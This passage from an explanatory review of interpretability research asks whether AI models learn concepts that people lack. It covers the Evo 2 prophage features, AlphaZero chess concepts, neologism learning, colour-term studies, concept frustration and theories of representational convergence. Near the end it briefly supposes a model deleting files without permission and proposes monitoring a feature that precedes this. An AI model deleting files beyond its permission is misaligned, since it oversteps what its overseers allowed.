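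An independent test found the feature less reliable than the original examples suggest. In *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA models, Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) ran the feature on 80 bacterial genomes with 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or fired elsewhere. After they smoothed and filtered the signal, its average score was 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional program scored about 0.79.

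Some apparent false alarms may be prophages missing from the database. Evo 2's developers examined the three unannotated regions where the feature was most active and found genes associated with prophages, including genes for integrases, enzymes that insert DNA into a genome. Because they chose regions this way, these three are weak evidence of how often an apparent false alarm is a real prophage.

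Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues checked this more systematically, though for DNA models in general and not for feature 19746. They reviewed all 305 regions that at least two models had flagged and the reference annotations had missed:

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely phage | 22 |
| Possible phage | 92 |
| Weak phage signal | 113 |
| Genomic island or similar mobile DNA | 47 |
| Unlikely phage | 31 |

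So the database was incomplete, and a prediction that conflicts with it isn't always wrong. But only 7% of the regions were likely phages. The reviewers think most of the flagged regions are real mobile DNA that resembles a prophage. If so, these models may be using a broader category than the one biologists were testing for. This is also the main rival explanation of feature 19746.

Another Evo 2 feature fires just after mutations that shift a gene's reading frame and mutations that end the protein early. It seems to group mutations by how much harm they do, but the developers had specified this grouping in their search. They looked for features that ranked highly for both kinds of mutation and excluded any that also ranked highly for milder ones. Finding a match is therefore less surprising than if someone had come across the feature by chance.

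The developers also used features for the coding and non-coding parts of human genes to annotate the woolly mammoth genome, which was not in Evo 2's training data. The result shows that the features work on a new genome, but the training data did include the genome of the African elephant, a close relative of the mammoth. The reference annotations used to check the result were also derived from the elephant.

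### Chess concepts taught to grandmasters

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested groupings found in the chess program AlphaZero by teaching them to people. AlphaZero was trained by playing against itself, without any human games. Each candidate concept was a direction in its activations that separated the lines of play it chose from those it searched but did not choose.

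Most directions of this kind are useless for teaching, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. To test whether a concept could be taught, they trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on example positions for it and checked whether that version then chose moves more like the full version's in new positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. The second filter tested novelty, keeping a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's own games accounted for it better than patterns from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates, so about 17 out of 1,000 would pass both filters.

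Four top grandmasters then worked through 36 to 48 puzzles each. They solved some unaided, studied AlphaZero's preferred moves in others, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four did better at the end, by between 6 and 42 percentage points, and the smallest gain was about one more correct answer.

The result is encouraging, but the study had only four participants and no control group. The grandmasters might have improved through practice, or they might have learned a general lesson, such as taking odd-looking moves more seriously. A control group could have studied AlphaZero's moves in positions unrelated to the concepts in the final puzzles. If those players had improved as much, the gains wouldn't be evidence that anyone had learned a particular concept.

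The puzzles also measured agreement with AlphaZero. AlphaZero plays far better than any person, so agreeing with it is usually a good idea, but its moves aren't quite an external ground truth in the way a verified prophage is. A player could independently confirm a concept's value by using it to win games.

The filters rule out calling a concept new merely because nobody could find a human concept to match it. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could identify human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy from its early layers, but with only 50% to 65% from its deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. The drop in accuracy could mean that the deeper layers contain new concepts, but it could also mean that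 they store the human ones in a form that is harder to read, or discard them once they are no longer needed. Successfully teaching another player from examples at least shows that the examples contain something to learn.

### New words for a model's concepts

The grandmasters learned from examples and didn't need a name for what they had learned, but Hewitt and colleagues think names would help. Chess players use words like "fork" and "pin" to avoid describing the arrangement of pieces each time, and the researchers expect people to need a similar vocabulary for AlphaZero's ideas.

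Hewitt and colleagues mostly accept that people can already describe anything with a long enough phrase, but they argue that new words are still useful because long descriptions are hard to build on. Having the word "house", for example, makes it easy to form "houseboat" and "courthouse". They also argue that a new word guards against wishful thinking. Researchers once found a unit that tracked the sentiment of text and called it the "sentiment neuron". Calling it "sentiment-M", with M for machine, would have reminded people that the model's version might differ from the human one. The label "transit infrastructure" has the same problem as "sentiment neuron", because it is so familiar that it discourages people from asking about the through-holes.

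Hewitt and colleagues create such words by adding a new entry to a language model's vocabulary and training only the numbers that represent it, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. They used two of their words to convey human concepts to the model, one for the length of an answer and one for variety among answers. They used a third to learn about a concept from the model. They trained it to stand for the model's own standard for a good answer, then used it in prompts to see what kind of answers the model gave.

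*Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025) also asks the model to explain the new word. In one experiment, the researchers trained a word to make the model answer incorrectly, starting from the numbers for the ordinary word "single". They then gave the model a questionnaire that asked, for example, what such responses are like or how it would plan one. Some questions produced nothing useful, but the model did describe the word as meaning incorrect answers. The researchers also put descriptions in a prompt to test whether they produced the same behaviour as the word.

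Some of the descriptions contained "machine-only synonyms", ordinary words that people see as unrelated but that affect the model in similar ways. A feature that fired on two such words would look polysemantic, even though the model uses them similarly.

"Incorrect answers" is a human concept, and the researchers knew the right description in advance, so it is a fair test of the method. A concept that people lack would be harder to describe because the model would have only existing words to use. Models' descriptions of themselves can also be wrong, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's description of how it adds was.

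For people, the test would be whether they can use the word correctly in new cases, but they could pass it by memorizing a list of categories. Students could learn an invented word for everything that activates neuron 4e:55 just by remembering "cats and cars". A better test would hold back a whole category when teaching the word. If people learned a word for the transit feature from ferries and tunnels alone, and then correctly applied it to through-holes, they would have learned something that the three share. Students taught the 4e:55 word using only cats would have no reason to apply it to cars.

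Lacking a word is also different from lacking a concept. Pierucci and colleagues mention that Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. English speakers use one word for both but have no trouble learning the difference.

### When a lesson fails

Even the carefully selected AlphaZero concepts didn't always get across, and Schut and colleagues describe one lesson that failed. There are several possible reasons for a failure like this:

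- The direction may not represent one concept, so the examples have nothing in common to learn.
- The examples may illustrate several ideas at once, and the learner may pick up the wrong one.
- The learner may lack some prerequisite. Hewitt and colleagues borrow a principle from the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, that people learn best what is just beyond their present ability. A beginner might learn nothing from a lesson that helps a grandmaster.
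- The learner may understand the idea but be unable to calculate far enough ahead to use it.

The teachability filter makes the first of these less likely. If another network can learn from the examples and apply the lesson to new positions, the examples contain usable information, and a person's failure to learn from them must have another explanation. The filter doesn't rule out a mixture, though, because a network could learn two unrelated ideas from one set of examples. Researchers could check for this by training a network on part of the set and testing it on the rest, as in the test with ferries and through-holes.

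A failed lesson therefore shows only that a particular person didn't learn from particular examples in the time available. The evidence that a concept is beyond human reach would be stronger if many experts failed to learn it after long study with different teaching materials, while other networks kept learning it easily. Even then, someone might later find a better explanation. In a single term, students now learn mathematics that took the best mathematicians centuries to work out.

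## What ontology mismatch means and how it could be detected

The transit feature may seem odd only because English has no short word for "a way across or through an obstacle". An ontology mismatch, in which a model's categories have no simple counterpart among human ones, can be as slight as that or much more serious. It comes in roughly four grades:

| Grade | What people lack | Example | What would close the gap |
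|---|---|---|---|
| Missing word | A short name for something they can already pick out | Languages with one word for green and blue | A new word |
| Boundary drawn elsewhere | A category with the same edges | Berinmo colour terms, for English speakers | Practice with cases near the edge |
| Missing dimension | A quantity in which the cases vary | Depth, for someone who thinks the world is flat | A new concept, and perhaps changes to old ones |
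| No adequate translation | Any concept that would do, even after a long explanation | No confirmed example | Possibly nothing |

The degree of mismatch matters to anyone who wants a model to report what it knows in human terms. The model could paraphrase a concept that humans only lack a word for, but its report would have to omit or distort a concept that can't be translated.

### Colour terms

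Human languages provide examples of the two mildest grades. Speakers of Tsimane', a language of the Bolivian Amazon, tend to use one term for all of green and blue, according to *Color naming in Tsimane'–Spanish bilinguals indicates that differential experience with content domains*. *Cross-cultural differences in visuo-spatial processing and the culture-fairness of visuo-spatial intelligence tests* points out that people whose language doesn't name the two colours separately may still see the difference, so they may lack only a word.

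Languages can also draw the boundaries between categories in different places. When Tsimane'–Spanish bilinguals chose colour chips for seven colours in both languages, their choices were similar for five colours, but "blue" and "brown" covered different chips in each language. *The Sapir-Whorf Hypothesis and Probabilistic Inference* describes a test in which people briefly saw a colour and then had to pick it out of a pair. English speakers did better when the pair straddled the English boundary between green and blue. Speakers of Berinmo, a language of Papua New Guinea, did better across Berinmo boundaries but not across English ones.

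Russian has no single word for blue, so speakers have to choose between *goluboy* (lighter) and *siniy* (darker). In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination* (Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues, 2007), Russian speakers sorted 20 shades into these two categories, while English speakers sorted them into light and dark blue. The average boundary on the scale of shades was at 8.7 for the Russian speakers and 8.6 for the English speakers. English speakers can therefore draw the Russian boundary, although they have no basic words for the two sides.

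A missing word might still affect how people process colours. Winawer and colleagues timed people as they judged which of two squares matched a third. When the two squares were similar in colour, Russian speakers were faster if the colours had different Russian names (1,164 milliseconds) than if they shared one (1,288 milliseconds), while English speakers showed no such difference. The Russian speakers lost this advantage when they silently rehearsed digits, but not when they remembered a spatial pattern, which suggests they were using the colour names during the task.

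Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) questioned this result in *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*. The original experiment had only four trials per pair of colours, and dark pairs are harder to tell apart, which could have slowed responses to pairs with the same name. Using more trials per pair, they found no speed advantage at the boundary between *siniy* and *goluboy*, but found one between *goluboy* and green. The boundary between the blues also moved towards lighter shades when people saw light shades more often. These results make the original effect doubtful, although the test wasn't an exact replication because they could reproduce only 15 of the 20 colours.

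Labels can affect what the units in a neural network respond to. In *How language modulates color perception in a brain-constrained deep neural network*, a network trained with Russian colour labels had an average of 29.1 neurons specific to single shades of blue, compared with 26.4 in a purely perceptual version. The number of neurons shared by the green shades, which all had the same label, rose from 6.1 to 15.8. A unit that spans several things may therefore reflect a human word in the training data rather than a category foreign to people.

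### Concepts with no human counterpart

The most serious grade is the subject of *Xeno-Interpretability*, in which Pierucci and colleagues divide the distinctions that a model represents and uses, *M*, into two sets:

$$M = H \cup X, \qquad H \cap X = \varnothing$$

*H* contains the model's distinctions that people can adequately relate to concepts available to them. *X* contains the rest of the model's distinctions, called xeno-representations. Neither set includes human concepts that the model lacks.

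The boundary between *H* and *X* is less clear than the notation suggests, because "available" could mean available now or ever. If it means now, AlphaZero's chess concepts moved from *X* to *H* when grandmasters learned them, but if it means ever, they were always in *H*. Pierucci and colleagues describe their subject as concepts that people may be incapable of representing, yet they also hope that people will eventually understand some of them. One of their hypothetical examples, the "echoid", makes distant words more likely to share a particular spelling feature. They say people could describe it completely, which would put it in *H* by their own definition.

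Their more useful distinction is between identifying a representation and interpreting it. Researchers have identified a representation when they can locate it, reproduce its pattern of activity and change it with stable effects. They have interpreted it when they can say what it represents. For example, researchers located one feature before they worked out that it tracked base64 strings that encode readable text.

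*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026) takes a behaviourist view, on which SAE features get their meaning from the causal chains they take part in. On this view, a complete account of what activates a feature and what the feature affects would be an account of its meaning, even if nobody could shorten that account to a phrase.

### Three signs of a candidate

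Pierucci and colleagues propose looking for structures with three properties:

- **Reproducible.** Researchers can find the structure again across a defined set of contexts.
- **Causally active.** Changing it changes the model's computation or behaviour.
- **Unstable under labelling.** Attempts to describe it give weak or conflicting answers, although the structure itself stays the same.

They write the causal test as

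$$P(Y \mid do(Z = z + \delta)) \neq P(Y \mid do(Z = z))$$

Here *Z* is the structure's activity, *do* means that researchers set it directly, and *Y* is any outcome they can measure. The outcome can be an unfamiliar one, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of an answer both contain the letter "a". Researchers should compare the effect with that of random directions of matched size, and check that the intervention hasn't just made the text incoherent. They should also choose the structure and the outcome on one set of data and test them on another, because a search through enough combinations will turn up a striking effect by chance.

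These signs are sensible, but an ordinary polysemantic unit could show all three. The neuron that responds to cats and cars can be found again in any set of photographs that contains both. Changing it could well affect the network's answers, and labellers might call it "cats" one day and "cars" the next. *SAGE* (2025) notes that labelling methods that write a description in a single pass fail to account for features with several distinct patterns. Labels may therefore vary more because of the labeller than because of the concept.

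The paper reports no experiments, and its examples are hypothetical. The one closest to a spanning feature responds to:

- a deceptive promise in a conversation
- a deceptive cadence, in which music seems about to reach its home chord but goes to another
- an exception that changes how a legal rule applies
- a late branch that changes the result of a computer program
- a picture in which the object that first stands out turns out to be part of the background

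People can see that each involves an expectation that later changes. Pierucci and colleagues suggest that the model might represent something more precise, which "expectation violation" only approximates.

That would take more evidence than the list provides. If the feature also fired on plot twists, punchlines and every other overturned expectation, the ordinary phrase would describe it well. The feature would be a better candidate if it fired on only some overturned expectations, in a pattern that held across all five domains but that nobody could state. It would also have to affect later computation in the same way in each domain.

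In another thought experiment, they imagine steering a model gradually from its representation of love to its representation of Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. They accept that any such space has a halfway point, which is interesting only if the model uses it. But they also treat smooth, repeatable changes in the output as informative. Such changes would be hard to avoid, because a network's output scores normally vary continuously with its activations, and the same activations produce the same scores.

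### The cardinality argument

Pierucci and colleagues also argue that there are far more possible distinctions than descriptions. A state is one possible list of activations at one place in a network, and a property is any set of states, such as all those in which a certain feature is active. If there are infinitely many states, Cantor's theorem implies that no numbered list can contain every property. But all finite descriptions, whether in words, mathematics or code, can be put in a numbered list, ordered from shortest to longest. Some properties therefore have no finite description.

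Real networks have a finite number of states, so any property could in principle be described by listing the states that have it, but the list might be impossibly long. Ten neurons that are each either on or off have 1,024 possible states and 2¹⁰²⁴ (about 10³⁰⁸) possible properties. An alphabet of 30 characters allows only about 10¹⁴⁸ descriptions of up to 100 characters, so fewer than one property in 10¹⁶⁰ can have a description that short.

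Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that none of this shows that a model learns a property people can't describe. Nearly all such properties are arbitrary collections of states that would be useless to any network.

The weights of a stored network provide a finite description of any property it computes. For example, an SAE feature on GPT-2's 768 activations needs 768 weights and an offset to specify when it is active. At 16 bits per number, these take up about as much space as 1,500 characters of plain text. Cantor's theorem guarantees that some properties have no finite description, so no such feature could track them. The difficulty is that people can have all 769 numbers and still not know what the feature represents, and a counting argument like Cantor's can't show how often that happens.

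### Concept frustration

A missing dimension is easier to test for, because it can disturb the relations between people's existing concepts. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the world is flat and navigates by distance to the North Pole and distance to the South Pole. The traveller expects one distance to rise as the other falls. But someone who dives into the ocean gets closer to both poles at once, which the traveller can't explain without the concept of depth.

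They look for this pattern in concept bottleneck models, which first predict a fixed list of human-chosen concepts and then answer using only those. For known concepts 1 and 2 and an SAE feature *j*, there is frustration if

$$\mathrm{sign}(Z_{12}) \neq \mathrm{sign}(S_{1j}\,S_{2j})$$

$Z_{12}$ is the similarity between the two known concepts, and $S_{1j}$ and $S_{2j}$ are their similarities to the feature. All three range from −1 to 1. Suppose that the two distances have a similarity of −0.4:

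| North distance and feature | South distance and feature | Product | Same sign as −0.4? | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | −0.4 | +0.16 | No | 0.16 |
| −0.4 | +0.4 | −0.16 | Yes | 0 |

The top row is like depth, which is opposed to both distances. The distances are also opposed to each other, although one would expect two things opposed to a third to go together. The score for a pair of concepts is the largest absolute value of any conflicting product among all the SAE's features.

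Three things can easily all be opposed to one another, though Parisini and colleagues call this a contradiction. The hours someone spends on sleep, work and everything else add up to 24, so more of one leaves less for the others. If all three vary equally, each pair has a correlation of −0.5 and the score is 0.25. Someone who had considered only sleep and work could add the missing category without changing their idea of sleep.

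**Measuring similarity.** The simplest measure is Euclidean, the ordinary cosine between two directions in activation space. Parisini and colleagues prefer a task-aligned measure, which gives more weight to directions that affect the answer:

$$\text{similarity}(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u}^\top \bar{F}\,\mathbf{v}}{\sqrt{\mathbf{u}^\top \bar{F}\,\mathbf{u}}\,\sqrt{\mathbf{v}^\top \bar{F}\,\mathbf{v}}}, \qquad \bar{F} = \text{average of } p(1-p)\,\mathbf{g}\mathbf{g}^\top$$

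Here *p* is the probability of "yes" according to a separate classifier with no bottleneck, and $\mathbf{g}$ is the direction that raises the classifier's score fastest. The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.01 when *p* is 0.01 or 0.99, so the least certain cases get the most weight. If $\mathbf{g}$ pointed the same way in every case, all similarities would be +1 or −1 and their signs could never conflict, so the method works only if the direction of $\mathbf{g}$ varies between cases.

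**Round and flat worlds.** To test the measure, Parisini and colleagues simulated a treasure hunt. The models received 64 noisy numbers that encoded a location and had to judge whether it was near a reference point. The bottleneck model was taught the two distances but not depth. In the round world, greater depth shortens both distances, while in the flat world it affects neither. These are the average scores over 50 simulations of each:

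| Measure | Round world | Flat world | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-aligned | 0.198 | 0.126 | 0.0054 |
| Euclidean | 0.0447 | 0.0485 | 0.118 |

Only the task-aligned measure distinguished the two worlds (a supplementary table gives a *p*-value of 0.0059). Parisini and colleagues included only cases with *p* between 0.2 and 0.8. Of the five ranges they tried, this one gave the strongest result, though the other four gave results in the same direction.

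The flat world should have had no frustration, but its score was nearly two-thirds of the round world's. In practice, researchers have no flat world to compare their model with, so they couldn't tell from a score of 0.126 whether a concept was missing.

The round world also doesn't quite match the thought experiment. At any fixed depth, the distance to one pole always rises as the distance to the other falls. But the simulated treasure could be at any depth, and deeper locations tend to be closer to both poles. Over the whole sample, this gives the two distances a weak positive correlation of about 0.14. The measure detected some difference between the worlds, but it may not have been the conflict of signs that the thought experiment describes.

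**Simulations with controlled correlations.** Parisini and colleagues then generated 600 datasets in which they could set how hidden concepts related to known ones:

| Hidden concepts | Task-aligned score | Bottleneck model's accuracy | Unrestricted model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent of known ones | 0.016 | 78.3% | 93.5% |
| Correlated, signs agree | 0.028 | 71.8% | 93.6% |
| Correlated, signs conflict | 0.037 | 69.9% | 93.6% |

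The score was highest when the signs conflicted, but more than half of the increase occurred even when they agreed. A higher score could therefore just mean that a hidden concept is correlated with known ones. Most of the accuracy loss also occurred without conflict.

They also derived the best accuracy that anyone could achieve from the known concepts alone:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{T_1 + 2T_2 + T_3}{T_4 + \sigma^2}}$$

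$T_1$ is the useful signal in the known concepts, $T_3$ is the hidden signal that someone can infer from them, and $T_4$ is the hidden signal that no one can infer from them. $\sigma^2$ is noise. $T_2$ is positive if the known and inferred signals favour the same answer and negative if they favour opposite ones. With $T_1 = 1$, $T_3 = 0.2$ and a denominator of 1, changing $T_2$ from 0.3 to −0.3 lowers the best accuracy from 79.6% to 71.0%. But in the 600 datasets, $T_2$ didn't differ reliably between agreeing and conflicting signs (*p* = 0.742), so it doesn't explain why the models did worse when the signs conflicted.

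Parisini and colleagues also tried the method on real data. In 28,000 news headlines labelled as sarcastic or not, positive and negative sentiment were inversely correlated, but the intensity of sentiment was positively correlated with both. In 887 photographs of gulls and terns, white upperparts were positively correlated with a gull-like shape, while a solid wing pattern was positively correlated with white upperparts but negatively correlated with the shape. For each task, they trained one bottleneck model on the first two concepts and another on all three.

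| Task | Score without the third concept | Score with it | Accuracy without it | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarcasm | 0.045 | 0.005 | 72.8% | 80.5% |
| Gulls and terns | 0.068 | 0.006 | 63.9% | 75.5% |

Adding the third concept made the first two fit the SAE's features better, as the theory predicts. But the evidence is weak. The *p*-value was 0.0488 in both tasks, from ten training runs that shared most of their data. The gains in accuracy weren't statistically significant in either task, nor were the changes in the Euclidean score.

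Parisini and colleagues knew the missing concept in advance and chose sets of three concepts with the right pattern of correlations. In a harder test, the third concept would be hidden from the researchers too, and they would try to recover "intensity of sentiment" by inspecting the SAE feature with the largest conflict. If that worked, the method could help people find dimensions they hadn't considered. It still couldn't show that a dimension has no human translation, because a conflict of signs looks the same whether or not people can understand its cause.

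### Badly extracted or not yet understood

The main objection to any claimed xeno-representation is that the feature may be badly extracted, or that people may not have understood it yet. Both happen often enough to be the default explanation. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE may contain features that the original network lacks. They also describe small networks trained on group operations, a type of abstract algebra. Researchers first explained these networks using representation theory. A second team found that account incomplete and proposed one based on cosets (a way of dividing up a group), and a third found both accounts incomplete and offered a framework that covered them. All three explanations came from human mathematics, although the networks had seemed partly mysterious.

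Evaluation methods can also rule out unfamiliar concepts from the start. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) requires every unit in an explanation to be interpretable to humans. That is reasonable for explaining a model to people, but a real xeno-representation would fail this requirement by definition. Pierucci and colleagues suspect that search methods in general favour familiar concepts.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network give a wrong answer. Ronge and colleagues cite the philosopher Timo Freiesleben's view that research on these examples suggests networks learn both human and non-human concepts. They consider it an open question whether people could understand the non-human ones.

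Different evidence would count against each ordinary explanation:

| Ordinary explanation | Evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The labeller missed a describable pattern | Labels still conflict after labellers have repeatedly tested and revised their hypotheses |
| The extraction method created the feature | Other methods and training runs recover it, and changing it has specific effects that matched random directions don't |
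| The feature mixes several concepts | Its activity from one kind of passage still works when researchers insert it into another kind |
| People haven't understood it yet | People keep failing to predict its activity in new cases, while another network succeeds |

SAGE's method would help find the missed patterns because it tests several explanations of a feature and refines them over many rounds. Evidence against a mixture could come from replacement experiments like the one in which Claude 3.5 Haiku used the same addition table for sums and a journal citation.

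The bottom row is the hardest to establish. Suppose people study a feature's examples for months and then predict its activity on a new kind of passage with 60% accuracy, while a network trained on the same examples reaches 95%. If people's accuracy was still rising, they would most likely just need more time. A missing human concept would become more plausible if accuracy had levelled off for many experts.

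Researchers wouldn't have to settle this before using the feature. Pierucci and colleagues point out that people can monitor or constrain a structure whose effects they know, even if they can't say what it represents. For example, a feature that reliably became active before a model deleted files without permission would be worth monitoring. But without knowing what it represented, researchers would have little basis for predicting when it would become active in untested situations.

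## Whether models and humans converge on the same concepts

How to interpret a feature that nobody can label depends partly on how often models' features represent concepts that people lack. Suppose labellers fail on every such feature and on 20% of all other features. If 1% of a model's features represent concepts that people lack, they make up about 5% of the features that labellers fail on. If 20% do, they make up about 56%. Nobody has measured the real share, so for now estimates rest on general arguments about what models learn.

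### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The best-known argument for a low estimate is John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis. A gear contains a huge number of jostling atoms, but its angle of rotation is all that anyone needs to know to predict its effect on the rest of the gearbox. *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* generalises this into three claims:

- **Abstractability.** For most physical systems, a short summary contains all the information that matters far away from the system.
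- **Human compatibility.** These summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.
- **Convergence.** Many kinds of minds and machines learn roughly the same summaries.

Chaos is one reason to expect such summaries. When balls bounce in a box without losing energy, tiny uncertainties about their positions grow until the positions are unpredictable, but the number of balls, their total energy and the volume of the box stay the same. Anyone who wants to predict the box's behaviour much later should therefore keep track of those quantities and ignore the rest.

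This is a good reason to believe the abstractability claim, but human compatibility doesn't follow from it. Physicists settled on the modern concept of energy only in the nineteenth century, though it is about as natural as any concept. A model could likewise have natural concepts that people today lack. Wentworth treats the hypothesis as empirical and proposes to test it by simulating physical systems in detail, calculating which information reaches distant parts, and checking whether people recognise that information.

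### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They argue for this by comparing real networks.

A vision model and a language model have different activations, so nobody can compare them number by number. Huh and colleagues instead used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found the nearest other pictures in the vision model's activation space, and for its caption, the nearest other captions in the language model's. The alignment score is the average share of these neighbours that match:

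$$\text{score} = \text{average over items } i \text{ of } \frac{|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

$N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the sets of *k* nearest neighbours in the two models. Language models that were better at predicting text had higher similarity scores with vision models. Among 78 vision models, those that could solve more tasks were more similar to each other.

Huh and colleagues suggest several reasons for this. Fewer representations suit many tasks than suit a few, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation if there is one, and training favours simple solutions. They also prove convergence for an idealised case, in which a network learns to tell whether two observations occurred close together. The similarity it assigns to observations *a* and *b* then approaches, apart from a constant,

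$$\log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}$$

which measures how much more often the two occur together than chance would predict. If every event in the world produces its own distinct picture and its own distinct caption, these probabilities are the same for pictures as for captions, and both networks learn the same similarities.

Real captions leave things out, so many different pictures can have the same caption and the proof no longer applies. More detailed captions produced better alignment, as the theory suggests. But the language–vision scores reached only 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference. They also acknowledge that AI developers often aim for human-like systems, and that this aim could itself cause convergence.

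Only a small part of this evidence involves people. Huh and colleagues estimated how similar colours are to each other, first from how often they occur together in images and then from language models. Both sets of similarities roughly matched how people perceive colours. This is some evidence that models and humans converge on the same concepts, though colour is an easy case because people choose the words and take most of the photographs.

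### Recalibrating the similarity scores

Larger networks can look more similar even if they have learned nothing in common. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify two causes. Some measures compare the overall geometry of two activation spaces, and the score expected by chance rises with the number of activations. Researchers also usually report the best-matching pair of layers. Two 12-layer networks have 144 possible pairs and two 48-layer networks have 2,304, so the best match between the deeper networks is likely to score higher by chance.

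To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to the pictures, then repeated the whole calculation, including the choice of layers. They did this many times to find a threshold that shuffled data would exceed only 5% of the time. The corrected score is

$$\text{calibrated score} = \max\left(\frac{\text{raw score} - \text{threshold}}{1 - \text{threshold}},\ 0\right)$$

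A raw score of 0.5 with a threshold of 0.4 therefore becomes 0.17. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how closely each measure tracked the language model's capability:

| Measure | What it compares | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities between all items | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape, after rotating one space to fit the other | 0.89 | 0.39 |
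| Neighbour overlap | Which items are the ten nearest | About 0.85 | About 0.85 |

The trend in overall geometry mostly disappeared, but the trend in neighbours remained. For any one pair of layers, two unrelated networks would have a neighbour overlap of about 0.01 by chance (10 in 1,023). A score of 0.16 is well above that, but still means that fewer than two of the ten neighbours match. Gröger and colleagues propose that networks converge only on which things are near which, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. They regard it as a refinement of the Platonic one, since networks that shared their whole geometry would also share neighbours.

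*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) argues that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while the other measures are global and depend on them. The paper therefore introduces a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each model, it joins all the items into one network with the smallest possible total link length, then counts the links two models share. This measure also rose with capability after calibration.

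You et al. found that alignment weakened at both scales when they gave less credit to links whose lengths differed between models. Their most tolerant setting still gives half credit to a link that is twice as long in one model as in the other. Their strictest setting removes nearly all credit for a difference of 0.1%, so it is unsurprising that alignment fails there. The gradual weakening between these settings is more informative.

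These results fit a mild mismatch between concepts better than a severe one. For example, two networks could both place ferries near bridges but place through-holes at different distances from them, so the boundary of "crossing" would differ between the networks. The scores average over about a thousand items, so they can't show whether this happens for any particular feature. SAE features vary with the random seed, but that isn't evidence against convergence here because the scores compare the networks' activations directly.

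### Natural latents

Convergence in practice doesn't guarantee that one agent can translate another's concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, look for conditions that would. A latent is a variable that an agent uses to explain its observations without observing it directly, such as the temperature of a gas. They consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about observations $X_1$ and $X_2$ but may use different latents. Alice's latent $\Lambda$ is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

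- **Mediation.** Once Alice knows $\Lambda$, neither observation tells her anything more about the other: $P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$.
- **Redundancy.** Alice could work out $\Lambda$ from either observation alone: $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$.

For example, suppose that half the coins in a bag land heads 90% of the time and the other half only 10% of the time. Alice draws a coin and flips it in two batches of ten. Her latent is the kind of coin. If she knows the kind, the first batch doesn't help her predict the second, so the mediation condition holds. Either batch alone nearly always reveals the kind, reducing her uncertainty from 1 bit to an average of about 0.003 bits, so the redundancy condition almost holds.

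Bob thinks about the coin differently, perhaps as the machine that made it and the weight of metal on each face. Wentworth and Lorell require only that his latents also satisfy mediation. If his latents left the kind of coin open, nine heads in the first batch would still make Bob expect more heads in the second, so the latents would not fully explain the connection between the batches. His latents must therefore determine which kind of coin it is, so Alice's concept can be calculated from them, whatever else they include.

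Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee. Bob could use the complete record of the first batch as his latent, because once he has it, the second batch tells him nothing more about the first. He could also use the complete record of the second batch. Alice's latent is therefore certain to be translatable only if it can be recovered from either record alone, which is the redundancy condition. If Bob's latent is natural too, translation works in both directions.

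### What the theorem assumes

Real concepts seldom meet the conditions exactly. Wentworth and Lorell work through a harder case with two batches of 1,000 flips of the same coin. The coin's chance of heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1, and the concept is whether heads or tails came up more often in a batch. The two batches usually have the same majority, but they can easily differ if the coin is nearly fair. On average, knowing one batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the other.

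The theorem limits how much uncertainty about the concept can remain for someone who knows a latent that mediates, in this case the coin's exact chance of heads:

$$\text{remaining uncertainty} \le \epsilon_{\text{mediation}} + 2\,\epsilon_{\text{redundancy}} = 0 + 2 \times 0.058 \approx 0.12 \text{ bits}$$

Translation therefore gets gradually worse as the conditions fail. The proven bound also gets looser as the number of separate observations grows, so Wentworth and Lorell suggest treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two groups of 500.

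The theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions about $X_1$ and $X_2$, though they may disagree about other things. The error terms don't cover a difference in these predictions, so the theorem doesn't apply to a model that predicts the observations much better than people do, which is the case where alien concepts seem most likely. A given pair of observations may also have no natural latent.

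Even when the guarantee applies, it concerns only information, so a model could contain everything needed to recover a human concept without having a feature that represents it. For example, if Bob's latent is a record of the first ten flips, Alice can find the kind of coin by counting heads, although Bob has no separate concept of it. The theorem sets no limit on how complicated such a calculation can be.

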